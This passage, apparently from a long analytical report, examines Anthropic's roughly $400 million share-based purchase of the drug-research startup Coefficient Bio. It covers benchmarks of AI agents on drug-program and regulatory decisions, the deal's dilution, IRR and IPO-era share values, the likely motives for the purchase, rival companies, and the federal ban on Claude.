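Seven of the tasks resembled real program decisions, in which the agent had to decide from several experiments whether to advance, hold or prioritize a drug. Agents passed only 35% of these runs. They usually succeeded when all the data pointed the same way. In a harder case, no compound both worked and spared healthy tissue, so the right answer was to advance none, but some agents advanced one anyway. Others rejected a drug combination despite strong evidence that it worked. Claude Opus 4.8 came last on the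 six decisions that allowed a full comparison, with 4 passes in 18 runs, though this sample is too small to rank models reliably.

The models have improved quickly. With the same supporting software, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 44.7% of all attempts, version 4.7 passed 49.3% and version 4.8 passed 59.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since then, so the best score today is probably higher.

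Orr Inbar, whose company QuantHealth simulates clinical trials with AI, told PharmaVoice that big technology companies often fail in this field because data and computing power aren't enough, and they also have to understand where people matter. Results from Le and colleagues give some idea of where people matter. Across all the models, the average pass rate was 57% on kinds of task that usually ask for a calculated value, a yes-or-no answer or a single item, but 24% on those where the agent had to pick a defensible group from many plausible candidates. Choosing among plausible options is also the hard part of planning research and finding opportunities.

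Wang's agents seem to have done much better, but the model they ran on, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had probably learned the outcomes of many of the test cases during its training. Wang gave the agents 45 past decisions from the drug industry, including ones about semaglutide for obesity and Pfizer's purchase of the cancer drug company Seagen, and asked whether to go ahead, stop, watch or find a partner. Wang kept the outcomes out of the prompts and provided only sources available at the time. Their decisions scored between 0.86 and 0.91 out of 1, depending on how Wang organized the agents. The tasks in TxBench-PP are a better guide to how an agent would handle a new drug.

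Wang also tested whether agents should copy a company's departments or work from one shared record of each drug's prospects. AI judges preferred the shared record by 26 cases to 19 when asked to look for commercial value. When asked about general decision quality, they preferred an improved version of the departments by 25 to 20. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the experiment gives little guidance on how to build a platform like Coefficient Bio's.

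A planner also needs good estimates of whether a trial will succeed. To prevent language models from recalling the answers, *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used trials whose results had not been published before a cutoff date. It contains 1,462 questions about 554 trials, such as whether a drug would do significantly better than the comparison treatment. Simple statistical models were competitive with language models and sometimes beat them. Letting the language models search the web had mixed results. A platform could use a statistical model for these estimates, but its agents would then add little to this part of the plan.

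The most relevant test of regulatory strategy is by Tang and colleagues, who asked five language models to choose a statistical design for each of 617 early cancer trials. They compared the answers with designs that experts had checked against the FDA's current expectations. The table gives the average for the five models. Balanced accuracy counts every type of design equally, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

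| What the models received | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the trial | 44% | 23% |
| Basic facts and details from the trial documents | 61% | 31% |
| The same, plus facts that the documents only imply | 81% | 53% |
| Basic facts, document details and an expert decision tree | 72% | 55% |
| All of the above | 87% | 73% |

The models struggled most with things the documents don't state outright. They most often misjudged whether side effects might appear so late that new patients would join before doctors knew if the dose was safe. When a trial added a new drug to a standard one with a known dose, they also tended to mistakenly recommend searching for the right dose of both. This mistake is easy to make, as the benchmark's own first labels show. When the experts rechecked 51 trials that those labels put in the two-drug group, they moved 31 out.

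The decision tree splits the choice into yes-or-no questions. Adding it to the trial documents raised balanced accuracy from 31% to 55%. This is encouraging for the platform idea, because a small company can build such a procedure around someone else's model. Some of the gain comes from the test's design, though, because Tang and colleagues used the same tree to produce the reference answers.

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) compared five purpose-built assistants with three general ones on 110 questions about the European Union's AI Act, and found that specialist development did not guarantee better answers. The AI Act is very different from drug law, but a startup selling a regulatory platform would face the same competition from general models.

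Regulatory documents must be accurate as well as strategically sound. Anthropic has since worked on such documents with Enveda, one of its partners in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026). *FDARxBench* (2026), developed with FDA staff who assess generic drugs, contains more than 17,000 questions about drug labels. The models tested repeatedly failed to tie their answers to the right passages, and they often answered questions when the label didn't contain the answer.

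## How was the company priced at $400 million, and what did the sellers get?

Neither side has explained publicly how they arrived at just over $400 million. Coefficient Bio had no known product or revenue, so they probably negotiated a price for the team. Anthropic's owners gave up about 0.1% of their company in the purchase. If Anthropic valued its shares at their February 2026 price, the sellers received the equivalent of 15.4 million of today's shares. Those were worth roughly $1.36 billion when the market closed on 20 November, though the sellers could not yet sell most of them.

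### What the purchase cost Anthropic's owners

In February 2026, seven weeks before the news of the purchase, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion. A post-money valuation is a private company's value including the new money, calculated as if every share were worth what the new investors paid. Those investors buy only a small part of the company.

A company that pays with new shares leaves its existing owners with as many shares as before but a smaller percentage of the total. Investors call this fall dilution. For $400 million of new shares at the February price, the dilution is (in millions of dollars):

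400 / (380,000 + 400) = 0.105%

Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic before the purchase therefore owned about 0.999% afterwards. The February round had diluted earlier owners by 7.9% (30/380), about 75 times as much.

BioSpace and others reported that Coefficient Bio had fewer than ten employees, which puts the price at more than $40 million per employee. PitchBook's database lists six people, which would make it $67 million each. But the staff did not receive all of the money, because Dimension owned half of the company. The other half comes to between $22 million and $33 million per employee, or less if there were other outside investors. Founders usually own much more than the people they hire, so some of the staff probably received far less than this average.

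### What Dimension earned

Dimension's half of the price was about $200 million. In its letter to investors, the firm boasted of an internal rate of return (IRR) of 38,513%, according to Newcomer. The IRR is the yearly growth rate that turns what an investor put in into what came out. For one payment in and one payment out, the formula is:

(1 + r)^t = multiple

Here r is the IRR, t is the time in years and the multiple is the payout divided by the cost. With an IRR of 38,513%, 1 + r is 386.13. Newcomer doesn't say how much Dimension invested or when, but the formula gives the cost for any assumed holding period.

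| Time between investment and sale | Multiple | Implied cost of Dimension's half | Implied value of the whole company at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 386.13^(6/12) ≈ 20 | $10.2 million | $20 million |
| 7 months | 386.13^(7/12) ≈ 32 | $6.2 million | $12 million |
| 8 months | 386.13^(8/12) ≈ 53 | $3.8 million | $8 million |

The costs in the table are inferred, but they are plausible because many startups raise a few million dollars in their first round. Dimension probably held its stake for at most eight months, since Coefficient Bio was formally founded about eight months before the sale. If Dimension paid in installments, its money was invested for less time on average, and the total was probably nearer the top of the range or above it.

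A 50% stake is unusually large for a venture capital firm, which more often takes about a fifth of a startup in an early round. Biotech investors sometimes help create a company and keep a bigger share. Dimension may have done that here, although this isn't in any of the reports.

The IRR makes a quick sale look better than it was, because it assumes the investment could keep growing at the same rate for a whole year. Dimension made 20 to 53 times its money, an extraordinary result but far less than the $386 per dollar that the IRR implies. If the same twentyfold gain had taken five years, the IRR would have been 81%, and over ten years, 35%. An investor who makes 10% in a week has an IRR of about 14,000%. The multiple and the profit in dollars are better guides to how much Dimension's investors gained.

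### Why pay in shares?

Anthropic was not short of cash, since the price was only 1.3% of the $30 billion it had just raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who covers AI, reports that the company had $131 billion on hand by the autumn and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It still lost about $80 billion in that half, mostly because of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. As Anthropic's share price rose, the notes became more valuable to their holders, and the company had to record the increase as a loss.

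Anthropic had other uses for its money, including commitments to buy computing power that Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion. Saving $400 million would cover only about 0.05% of those commitments.

A better explanation is that shares help keep the staff. Employees commonly earn their shares over about four years, a process called vesting, and lose the rest if they leave early. A buyer can impose similar terms on a founder's payment, whether in shares or cash, but shares also reward people for making the whole company more valuable.

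Stock also suited the sellers, because Anthropic was growing quickly and a stock market listing would eventually let them sell their shares. Under American tax law, sellers paid mainly in the buyer's stock can often postpone the tax on their gain, whereas sellers paid in cash usually owe it immediately.

They were taking a risk, however, because Anthropic had not yet filed for a listing in April. When Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft to the regulator on 1 June, it said the offering would depend on market conditions. Selling privately was difficult in the meantime. In May, Anthropic warned investors about selling or transferring its shares without the board's approval, according to the financial news site Caproasia. Employees sometimes got a chance to sell. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic launched a $5 billion to $6 billion share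 sale for current and former staff in February, but Coefficient Bio's team arrived too late for it.

Paying in stock also meant that the sellers shared in any later rise in Anthropic's value, whereas $400 million in cash would have been a fixed cost to Anthropic.

### What the shares became

Investors in the February round paid $259.14 a share, according to *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. At that price, the $400 million payment would equal about 1.54 million shares. Anthropic replaced each share with ten new ones on 17 September 2026, the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) reported. That turned the 1.54 million shares into 15.4 million and made the equivalent February price $25.91.

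On 28 May, less than two months after the purchase became public, Anthropic raised another $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Forge lists the main price in that round as $589.01 a share, or $58.90 after the split. By this measure, the sellers' stock had more than doubled in value.

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026. By 17 November it expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Demand was strong, and Anthropic announced a final price of $83 on 18 November. Trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that they closed at $88.30 a day later.

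The table assumes that the sellers received 15.4 million split-adjusted shares and kept them all.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share, adjusted for the split | All the sellers' shares | Dimension's half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Funding round | $25.91 | $400 million | $200 million |
| 28 May | Funding round | $58.90 | $909 million | $455 million |
| 18 November | Price set for the listing | $83.00 | $1.28 billion | $641 million |
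| 19 November | Close of first trading day | $97.17 | $1.50 billion | $750 million |
| 20 November | Close of second trading day | $88.30 | $1.36 billion | $682 million |

The sellers may have got a good deal from the start. If the share price rose at a steady rate between the February and May rounds, stock worth $400 million at the February price would have been worth nearly $600 million on 2 April. Neither side could have known the May price, but both would have seen how fast Anthropic's business was growing.

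Dimension's stake also shows how misleading an IRR can be. If it invested six months before the sale and has kept its shares since, it would have made about 67 times its money by 20 November, up from 20 times in April. Even so, its IRR would have fallen from 38,513% to about 4,000%, because the gain had taken more than twice as long.

The sellers' gain should be measured by the rise in Anthropic's share price, because scaling the $400 million by the company's total valuation would overstate it. The IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to Axios figures in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That is 3.9 times the February valuation, but the share price was only 3.2 times as high. The rest of the increase in valuation came from new shares, which brought in new money or went to employees and holders of notes. The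 sellers of Coefficient Bio did not benefit from these shares in the same way.

The press also counted Anthropic's shares in two ways. Cameron valued the company at $1.27 trillion after the first day. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put it at $1.6 trillion at the end of the week, even though the share price was lower by then. The first figure roughly covers existing shares, about 13.4 billion after the offering. The second is close to the fully diluted value, which adds shares that Anthropic may have to issue later for stock options, staff awards and convertible notes, for a total of about 18 billion. The 15.4 million shares from the purchase are less than 0.12% of either total.

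The sellers received far fewer shares than Anthropic sold to the public. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing announcement of 20 November 2026. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price.

### When the sellers can cash in

Most of the $1.36 billion was still unrealized in late November because existing shareholders had agreed to lock-ups, which stop them from selling for a time after a listing. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported that current and former employees and some other insiders could sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings from the first trading day. Coefficient Bio's former staff probably qualified for this exception on any shares that had vested.

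Dimension, an outside investor, was not in that group. Under the general schedule, other holders can begin selling on 15 December, 27 days after the date of the prospectus. MarketWatch lists further releases on 5 January, 19 January and 2 February 2027. Together, the four releases cover 1.31 billion shares, about 8% of the 15.5 billion under lock-up. A larger release of 1.7 billion follows Anthropic's results for 2026, and the rest are released in stages over the next year. If the standard terms apply to Dimension, it could not have sold any shares on the exchange by early December and will have to keep most of its stake for months.

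The sellers should easily find buyers once the lock-ups end, because their entire holding is less than 2% of the 857 million shares traded on the first day. The price is a bigger concern, as Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, expects the repeated releases to put downward pressure on it. But the shares would have to fall 71% from $88.30 before the sellers were worse off than if they had taken $400 million in cash, ignoring tax and interest.

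### The terms that could change these estimates

The price per share the two sides used matters most. They may have used the February price, or agreed on a higher one to reflect Anthropic's growth since then. Nasdaq Private Market, another marketplace for private shares, showed a price of $283.12 in February, 9% above the funding round. A lower price is also possible. Investors in funding rounds usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to their money back before other shareholders if the company is sold cheaply. Ordinary shares lack this protection, so appraisers often value them at less.

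The last two rows of the table are hypothetical prices, chosen to show how much the answer could move.

| Price used for the $400 million, before the split | Shares received, after the split | Value on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| $259.14 (February round) | 15.4 million | $1.36 billion |
| $283.12 (private marketplace) | 14.1 million | $1.25 billion |
| $388.71 (50% above the February round) | 10.3 million | $0.91 billion |
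| $194.36 (25% below the February round) | 20.6 million | $1.82 billion |

Even if the sellers received their stock at a price 50% above the February round's, it would still have more than doubled in value by November. US rules require a registration statement to list unregistered stock issues, and that list is the best place to check the number of shares.

Nobody has reported which class of share the sellers received, but the class should have little effect on the shares' value today. Anthropic has two classes that carry an economic interest, Class A with one vote per share and Class N with no votes, and their other rights are nearly identical. Class N belongs mainly to strategic business partners, so the sellers probably have Class A. Their votes would have little influence anyway, because a special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

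Vesting could matter much more. Dimension had no work left to do after the sale, so it probably received its shares outright. The founders and their staff may have to stay for years to earn theirs. If a founder was due $40 million of stock in equal yearly parts over four years and left after one year, they would keep $10 million, and Anthropic would have paid $30 million less than the headline price.

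Under US accounting rules, stock that a seller forfeits by leaving generally counts as pay for future work rather than as part of the purchase price, and the buyer records it as an expense over the years of service. If all of the other half depends on the sellers staying, Anthropic may have paid about $200 million for the company and promised about $200 million as pay for future work. The April reports don't give the split or specify whether any of the payment depends on scientific or commercial milestones, as it often does in biotech deals.

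### Did Anthropic overpay?

The argument that Anthropic overpaid starts with Dimension's return. If the inferred costs of Dimension's stake are right, an informed investor valued the company at $8 million to $20 million only months before the purchase. Coefficient Bio may have made a lot of progress in that time, but outsiders could not judge it, and the founders' best-known methods were already public.

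Half of the price also went to an investor, Dimension, that was not joining Anthropic. Anthropic could have tried to hire the founders directly by offering them the same $200 million in stock, without paying Dimension. That would have been cheaper, but founders have legal duties to their company, some might have refused to abandon it, and Anthropic would have had no right to the software they had written there. Buying the company brought over the whole team and its work at once, though $200 million is a high price for avoiding those problems.

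In the earlier drug development example, better planning was worth about $17 million per drug after discounting. If Anthropic could charge a tenth of this for its software, it would earn $1.7 million per drug and need about 235 drugs to recover $400 million. The industry has thousands of drugs in human trials, so the target isn't absurd. But the calculation assumes that the software works, that customers would pay this much and that Anthropic could not have built it without Coefficient Bio.

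The price is easier to judge against the stock that Anthropic gives its own employees than against its earlier purchases of Bun and Vercept, because Newcomer doesn't say what either cost. Cameron reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other shares or awards. At the listing price of $83, these were worth about $235 billion after subtracting the cost of exercising the options. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees at the end of September, so they held an average of about $44 million each.

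At the same share price, the half of the Coefficient Bio payment that did not go to Dimension was worth $641 million. Split among nine people, that is $71 million each, or 1.6 times Anthropic's average. Split among six, it is $107 million each. The payment to the team looks less extraordinary next to the wealth of Anthropic's own staff than the $400 million price for a tiny startup suggests.

But the average for current staff looks too high because former employees own some of the stock. Early employees, who joined when the shares were very cheap, also raise it a lot. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that about 600 early employees have more than $100 million each, while up to 2,800 have more than $10 million. Someone who joined in April 2026 on ordinary terms would probably have received far less than $44 million. The former Coefficient Bio staff may therefore be much better paid than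 other recent recruits, unless a large part of their stock depends on them staying at Anthropic.

Defenders of the deal can reply that it cost shareholders almost nothing. Anthropic had sales of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year. The November valuation of $1.6 trillion was about 24 times yearly sales. At that ratio, the purchase would need to add about $57 million a year in lasting sales to justify shares worth $1.36 billion, and one or two large contracts with drug companies might be enough to do that.

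This reply is persuasive about the risk to Anthropic, since an investor with $10,000 of Anthropic stock would have lost about $10 even if the purchase achieved nothing. It is a much weaker defense of the price, because almost any small purchase looks cheap next to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Ten bad purchases of this size would cost shareholders about 1%. The $57 million target also assumes investors will keep valuing Anthropic's sales so highly. At five times sales, the same $1.36 billion would require about $270 million in annual sales.

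Anthropic probably overpaid if it mainly wanted software or existing research. The purchase is easier to defend as a way to hire a team, because the best AI researchers were already very expensive and the possible gains from drug development are large. Of the missing facts, the vesting terms would be the most useful for judging the price. If the founders could leave after a few months with all their stock, Anthropic made a bad deal, but if they must stay for four years, about half of the $400 million was closer to a very generous salary.

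## Why did Anthropic want a drug-research company?

Anthropic most likely bought Coefficient Bio for its staff, who knew how to run drug programs and could help train Claude to do the same work. Until then, Anthropic had mainly offered drug companies a general-purpose model connected to scientific databases. Its leaders also believe that AI can speed up biology enormously, which helps explain why they chose this field. They may also have wanted to present a broader business to investors before the listing, but there is little evidence for that.

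### What Anthropic already sold to drug companies

Eric Kauderer-Abrams left a diagnostics startup in about July 2025 to lead Anthropic's biology team, which hardly existed at the time. According to The Next Web, his job was to make Claude the dominant AI model in biology. In October he told CNBC that he wanted "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work to run on Claude, as was already happening with coding (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

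Anthropic launched its first product for the field, Claude for Life Sciences, on 20 October 2025. Most of the new features were connectors, which let Claude use other companies' software and databases. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* lists connectors to Benchling, where laboratories record their experiments; PubMed, an index of biomedical papers; and 10x Genomics, whose tools measure gene activity in single cells.

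A scientist might ask, for example, which versions of an antibody had passed a stability test. Claude queries Benchling, receives only the records the scientist has permission to see, and answers with links to the original experiments. The connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic developed for linking AI to outside data. Anthropic also began writing "skills", folders of instructions and scripts that help Claude follow a set procedure. One of the earliest is for checking the quality of single-cell data.

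The model behind the launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, compared with 0.79 for humans and 0.74 for its predecessor. McKay noted in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Life Sciences with Benchling, PubMed Integration* that Anthropic had not detailed how it ran the test. A small lead on such a test is also weak evidence that a model could plan a research program.

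In January 2026 Anthropic added Claude for Healthcare, aimed at hospitals and insurers. It included infrastructure suitable for private medical records and connectors to Medicare's coverage rules and the standard diagnosis codes. In the same announcement, Anthropic expanded its life sciences product beyond preclinical research to clinical trials and regulatory work. It added connectors to Medidata's trial data, the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and databases of drug targets and active compounds.

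In Fierce Healthcare's *Anthropic launches Claude for Healthcare to turbocharge AI efficiency* (2026), Kauderer-Abrams described the launch as "not new models or even new products" but a coherent set of connectors. He said Claude would get skills for every stage from early discovery to selling the drug, and would then take on "increasingly large chunks of work" with more autonomy.

Several drug companies already used Claude. According to McKay, Sanofi reported that most of its employees used it daily. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reported from the announcement that Novo Nordisk had cut the time for clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. AbbVie and the Danish antibody company Genmab also used Claude, and *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features* (Kahn, 2026) added AstraZeneca to the list. Anthropic showed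 reporters a video in which Claude helped draft the plan for a Phase II trial of a hypothetical Parkinson's drug in about an hour instead of many days.

These results come from Anthropic and its customers, and they measure how fast Claude writes a document. A faster draft is useful, but the drug company still has to decide whether the trial is worth running.

### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described much larger ambitions in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* summarizes the results he imagines, which include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

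Amodei thinks that a small number of discoveries, many of them new tools such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology. In his view, a few talented researchers make a large share of these discoveries, and the clues are often available for years before anyone puts them together, so more intelligence should produce more discoveries. The AI he has in mind would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments and directing people or robots to run them, whereas most current tools only analyze data.

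Amodei predicts a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one, partly because cells grow and patients respond at their own pace, however clever the researcher is. But he argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Very effective drugs can move faster, as the Covid-19 vaccines did.

His reply is plausible for a drug with a large effect, but it assumes that AI will find many such drugs. It also doesn't help with side effects that take years to appear.

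Anthropic's biology team adopted Amodei's tenfold figure. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Biology & Life Sciences*, an Anthropic job advertisement, describes the team's goal as accelerating progress from early discovery onwards "by an order of magnitude". In May 2026, SynBioBeta reported that Anthropic wanted to cut the entire research and development timeline to a tenth. That is a harder target than Amodei's, because researchers could make ten times as many discoveries by working on many drugs at once, even if each drug still took ten years. Cutting the timeline to a tenth would bring a drug from idea to approval in about a year.

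Speeding up documents alone can't achieve either goal. If Claude saved ten weeks on each of three consecutive trials, it would shorten a ten-year program by 30 weeks, or about 6%. To get near a factor of ten, Claude would have to improve the choice of targets, drugs and trials, the work Coefficient Bio wanted to automate.

### Talent and a better product

Many observers thought Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for its staff. The Decoder's *Anthropic drops 400 million in shares on an eight-month-old AI pharma startup* gave talent as the likely reason, which is consistent with the startup having no known product and its whole team moving to Anthropic.

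It is less clear what kind of talent Anthropic wanted. The Next Web emphasized protein design, the subject of most of the founders' papers. But SynBioBeta's report on a talk by Kauderer-Abrams said Anthropic wanted expertise in the operational side of biotech, such as "choosing targets, selecting modalities, planning portfolios". A modality is a type of drug, such as a pill or an antibody. The wording is the reporter's, but it is the closest thing to an explanation of the purchase from Anthropic's side, and it matches what The Information's source said about the startup's platform.

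Kauderer-Abrams also described a problem that makes such people valuable. Anthropic can train a model on mathematics or code by giving it problems whose answers a computer can check. In biology, he said, there is often "no single unambiguous source of truth" to train on. For example, experienced people may largely agree on whether to attack a target with a pill or an antibody, but nobody knows if they are right until years later, and nobody ever sees how the rejected option would have done. Anthropic therefore needs experts who can turn such decisions into training problems and recognize good answers. Coefficient Bio's mix of machine-learning researchers and biotech executives suited this task unusually well.

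The main weakness of the talent explanation is that half of the price went to Dimension. Anthropic was also recruiting biologists in the ordinary way.

Anthropic would most naturally use this talent to build a better product for drug companies. The Next Web wrote that Anthropic's growth came overwhelmingly from coding, enterprise search and general productivity, and that the company had not yet achieved the deep integration that keeps customers in healthcare and life sciences. Connectors alone are unlikely to keep those customers, because PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov are public and any rival can link a model to them. A model that was better at assessing drug programs would be harder to copy. Kauderer-Abrams described Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before the purchase, as the first Claude model with extensive training in biology, so this effort was still at an early stage.

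The timing also supports the product explanation. Anthropic moved into clinical trials and regulatory work in January, and by early April it had bought a startup working on regulatory strategy. However, Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie had all signed up without Coefficient Bio. Coefficient's team of fewer than ten people also can't serve many customers, so it would have to improve the model they all use.

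### The mission and the investors

Biology also fits the company's stated mission. Amodei published his essay about a year and a half before the purchase, too early to have been written to justify it. Anthropic gives some academic scientists free access to its models through its AI for Science program. In February 2026 it announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, both nonprofit research organizations. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships, said Amodei's essay had inspired him, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026).

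But a company with no interest in humanity's welfare could have made the same purchase, because drug companies are rich customers. The mission also can't explain why Anthropic chose this startup or paid this much for it. Work on diseases that mainly affect poor people would be better evidence that the mission guides Anthropic, since it would cost the company money with little prospect of profit. The mission probably did influence the decision to make biology a priority in 2025, when there were easier industries to sell to.

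Anthropic may have bought Coefficient Bio to appeal to investors. It made the purchase in the spring and listed its shares in November. A company that depends heavily on selling coding tools looks safer to investors if it can point to another large market, and curing disease is a more attractive story than automating office work. The purchase was also cheap advertising, since it cost existing shareholders only about 0.1% of the company.

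Anthropic did not announce the purchase and gave it only three words in the prospectus, which counts against the idea that it bought the startup mainly to impress investors. It had also hired Kauderer-Abrams and released two sets of products before the purchase, so it could already show investors its work in life sciences. The listing may have made Anthropic's leaders more willing to spend shares on a new field, but it is the weakest of the four explanations.

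### Why buy a team instead of building one?

Anthropic had started its biology team from almost nothing in mid-2025 and was still advertising for researchers when it bought Coefficient Bio. Hiring people individually is cheaper and lets a company choose each of them, but it is slow, and new colleagues need time to learn how to work together. Coefficient Bio, a small company, had already brought together biologists, machine-learning researchers and dealmakers, who rarely share the same habits.

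Anthropic recently made two similar purchases, each time taking in a specialized technical team to improve a product it already had. As TechInformed points out, Anthropic said in December 2025 that it was buying Bun to speed up work on Claude Code, its programming tool. In February 2026 it said that buying Vercept would improve Claude's ability to operate a computer.

Bun is an imperfect precedent, however. Programmers already used its software widely, and anyone could inspect the code, so Anthropic knew what it was getting. With Coefficient Bio, it had to rely on private discussions and the founders' earlier work. Success is also harder to recognize, because a drug program that Claude helped plan may take a decade to succeed or fail, while Anthropic can measure within days whether Claude Code runs faster.

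### What the rivals sell, and who pays for failure

AI companies have entered drug research mainly by selling tools to drug companies, as Anthropic did before the purchase, or by developing drugs themselves.

OpenAI is the closest competitor among the toolmakers. Days before Anthropic's healthcare launch in January, it launched ChatGPT Health, where people can upload their medical records, and OpenAI for Healthcare, a set of tools for organizations. Kahn saw the timing as a sign of growing competition for lucrative industries. OpenAI has far more consumers, with over 800 million weekly users at that point, while Anthropic has concentrated on businesses. In biology, OpenAI has worked with Moderna on personalized cancer vaccines, and in late 2025 it was building a team for scientific discovery, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025).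 Google offers scientists a tool called Co-Scientist.

Google's parent, Alphabet, has also backed the most expensive attempt to develop drugs with AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet in 2021. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic raised $5 billion, more than 12 times the price of Coefficient Bio. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) reports a total of $7.7 billion over three rounds.

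Its main technology is a design engine that predicts, among other things, how tightly a compound will bind to its target, which helps chemists choose which compounds to make. The company uses the engine for its own programs in cancer and immune disease and for its partners' programs. In its November announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described only preclinical results and said they were "setting the stage for clinical entry". The Next Web's April report that Isomorphic's candidates were "now entering clinical trials" was therefore premature.

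Xaira Therapeutics combines antibody design with large experiments on cells. Its scientists switch off individual genes or add chemicals, measure how the cells respond, and train models to predict the effects of changes they have not tried. Marc Tessier-Lavigne, its chief executive, hopes these models will show which patients a drug can help. But he told the SynBioBeta audience that he didn't expect to be "pushing a button anytime soon" to get a finished drug candidate.

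Other firms design drugs for larger partners. BioSpace reported that in March 2026 Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico Medicine up to $2.75 billion in an expanded deal for AI-designed oral drugs. In deals like this, most of the money usually depends on the drugs passing agreed milestones.

| Company | What it offers | Who bears the loss if a drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the purchase | Access to Claude, with connectors to scientific tools | The drug company that uses it |
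| OpenAI | General models, healthcare products and joint work with drug companies | Mainly the drug company |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug candidates, its own and its partners' | Its investors for its own drugs, and both sides for partnered ones |
| Xaira | Its own drug candidates | Its investors |
| Insilico, in the Lilly deal | Drugs designed for a partner | Lilly loses what it has spent, and Insilico misses later payments |

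In the earlier example, a drug entering Phase II has an 18% chance of approval, in which case its owner makes $1.24 billion after paying for the trials. There is a 70% chance that the drug fails in Phase II and the owner loses $60 million, and a 12% chance that it fails in Phase III and the owner loses $260 million. A software supplier that charges a fixed $2 million receives that amount in every case.

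Selling tools is therefore much safer, and a supplier can serve hundreds of programs at once. But the supplier gives up nearly all of the reward from a successful drug. It also has little evidence of whether its advice was any good, because its customers own the results. This gives Anthropic, which lacks reliable answers to train on, a scientific reason to do its own research, as it has since begun to do.

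### The government's ban on Claude

Anthropic completed the purchase during a dispute with the US government that had shut it out of the health department. The company had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally uses against foreign adversaries.

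The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, disabled Claude for its staff on 2 March. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes one FDA employee as saying the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts".

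The ban threatened Elsa, the AI assistant that FDA staff use when they review applications for new drugs. The consulting firm Deloitte had built Elsa around Claude. Chew and Yang (2026) explained in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* that the FDA could not simply swap models, because the system for finding and summarizing documents was tuned to Claude and would need new tests. They advised drug companies to ask the agency which model it was using to review their submissions. Even before the switch, FDA staff had complained that Elsa invented facts and gave inconsistent answers.

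On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked both the president's order and Hegseth's designation. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) took effect seven days later, on 2 April, the day The Information broke the news of the purchase. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, then restored Anthropic's products to its platforms (GSA, 2026). HHS staff regained access to Claude and their old conversations, according to TechRadar's *Federal workers can access Claude AI again* (2026). The order did not require any agency to use Claude, so the FDA remained free to run Elsa on Gemini.

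Anthropic probably negotiated most of the deal while the ban was in force. It was buying expertise in dealing with drug regulators when the main American one, the FDA, could not use Claude. This suggests that its plans depended much more on selling to drug companies, which the president's order did not stop from using Claude, than on selling to the FDA.

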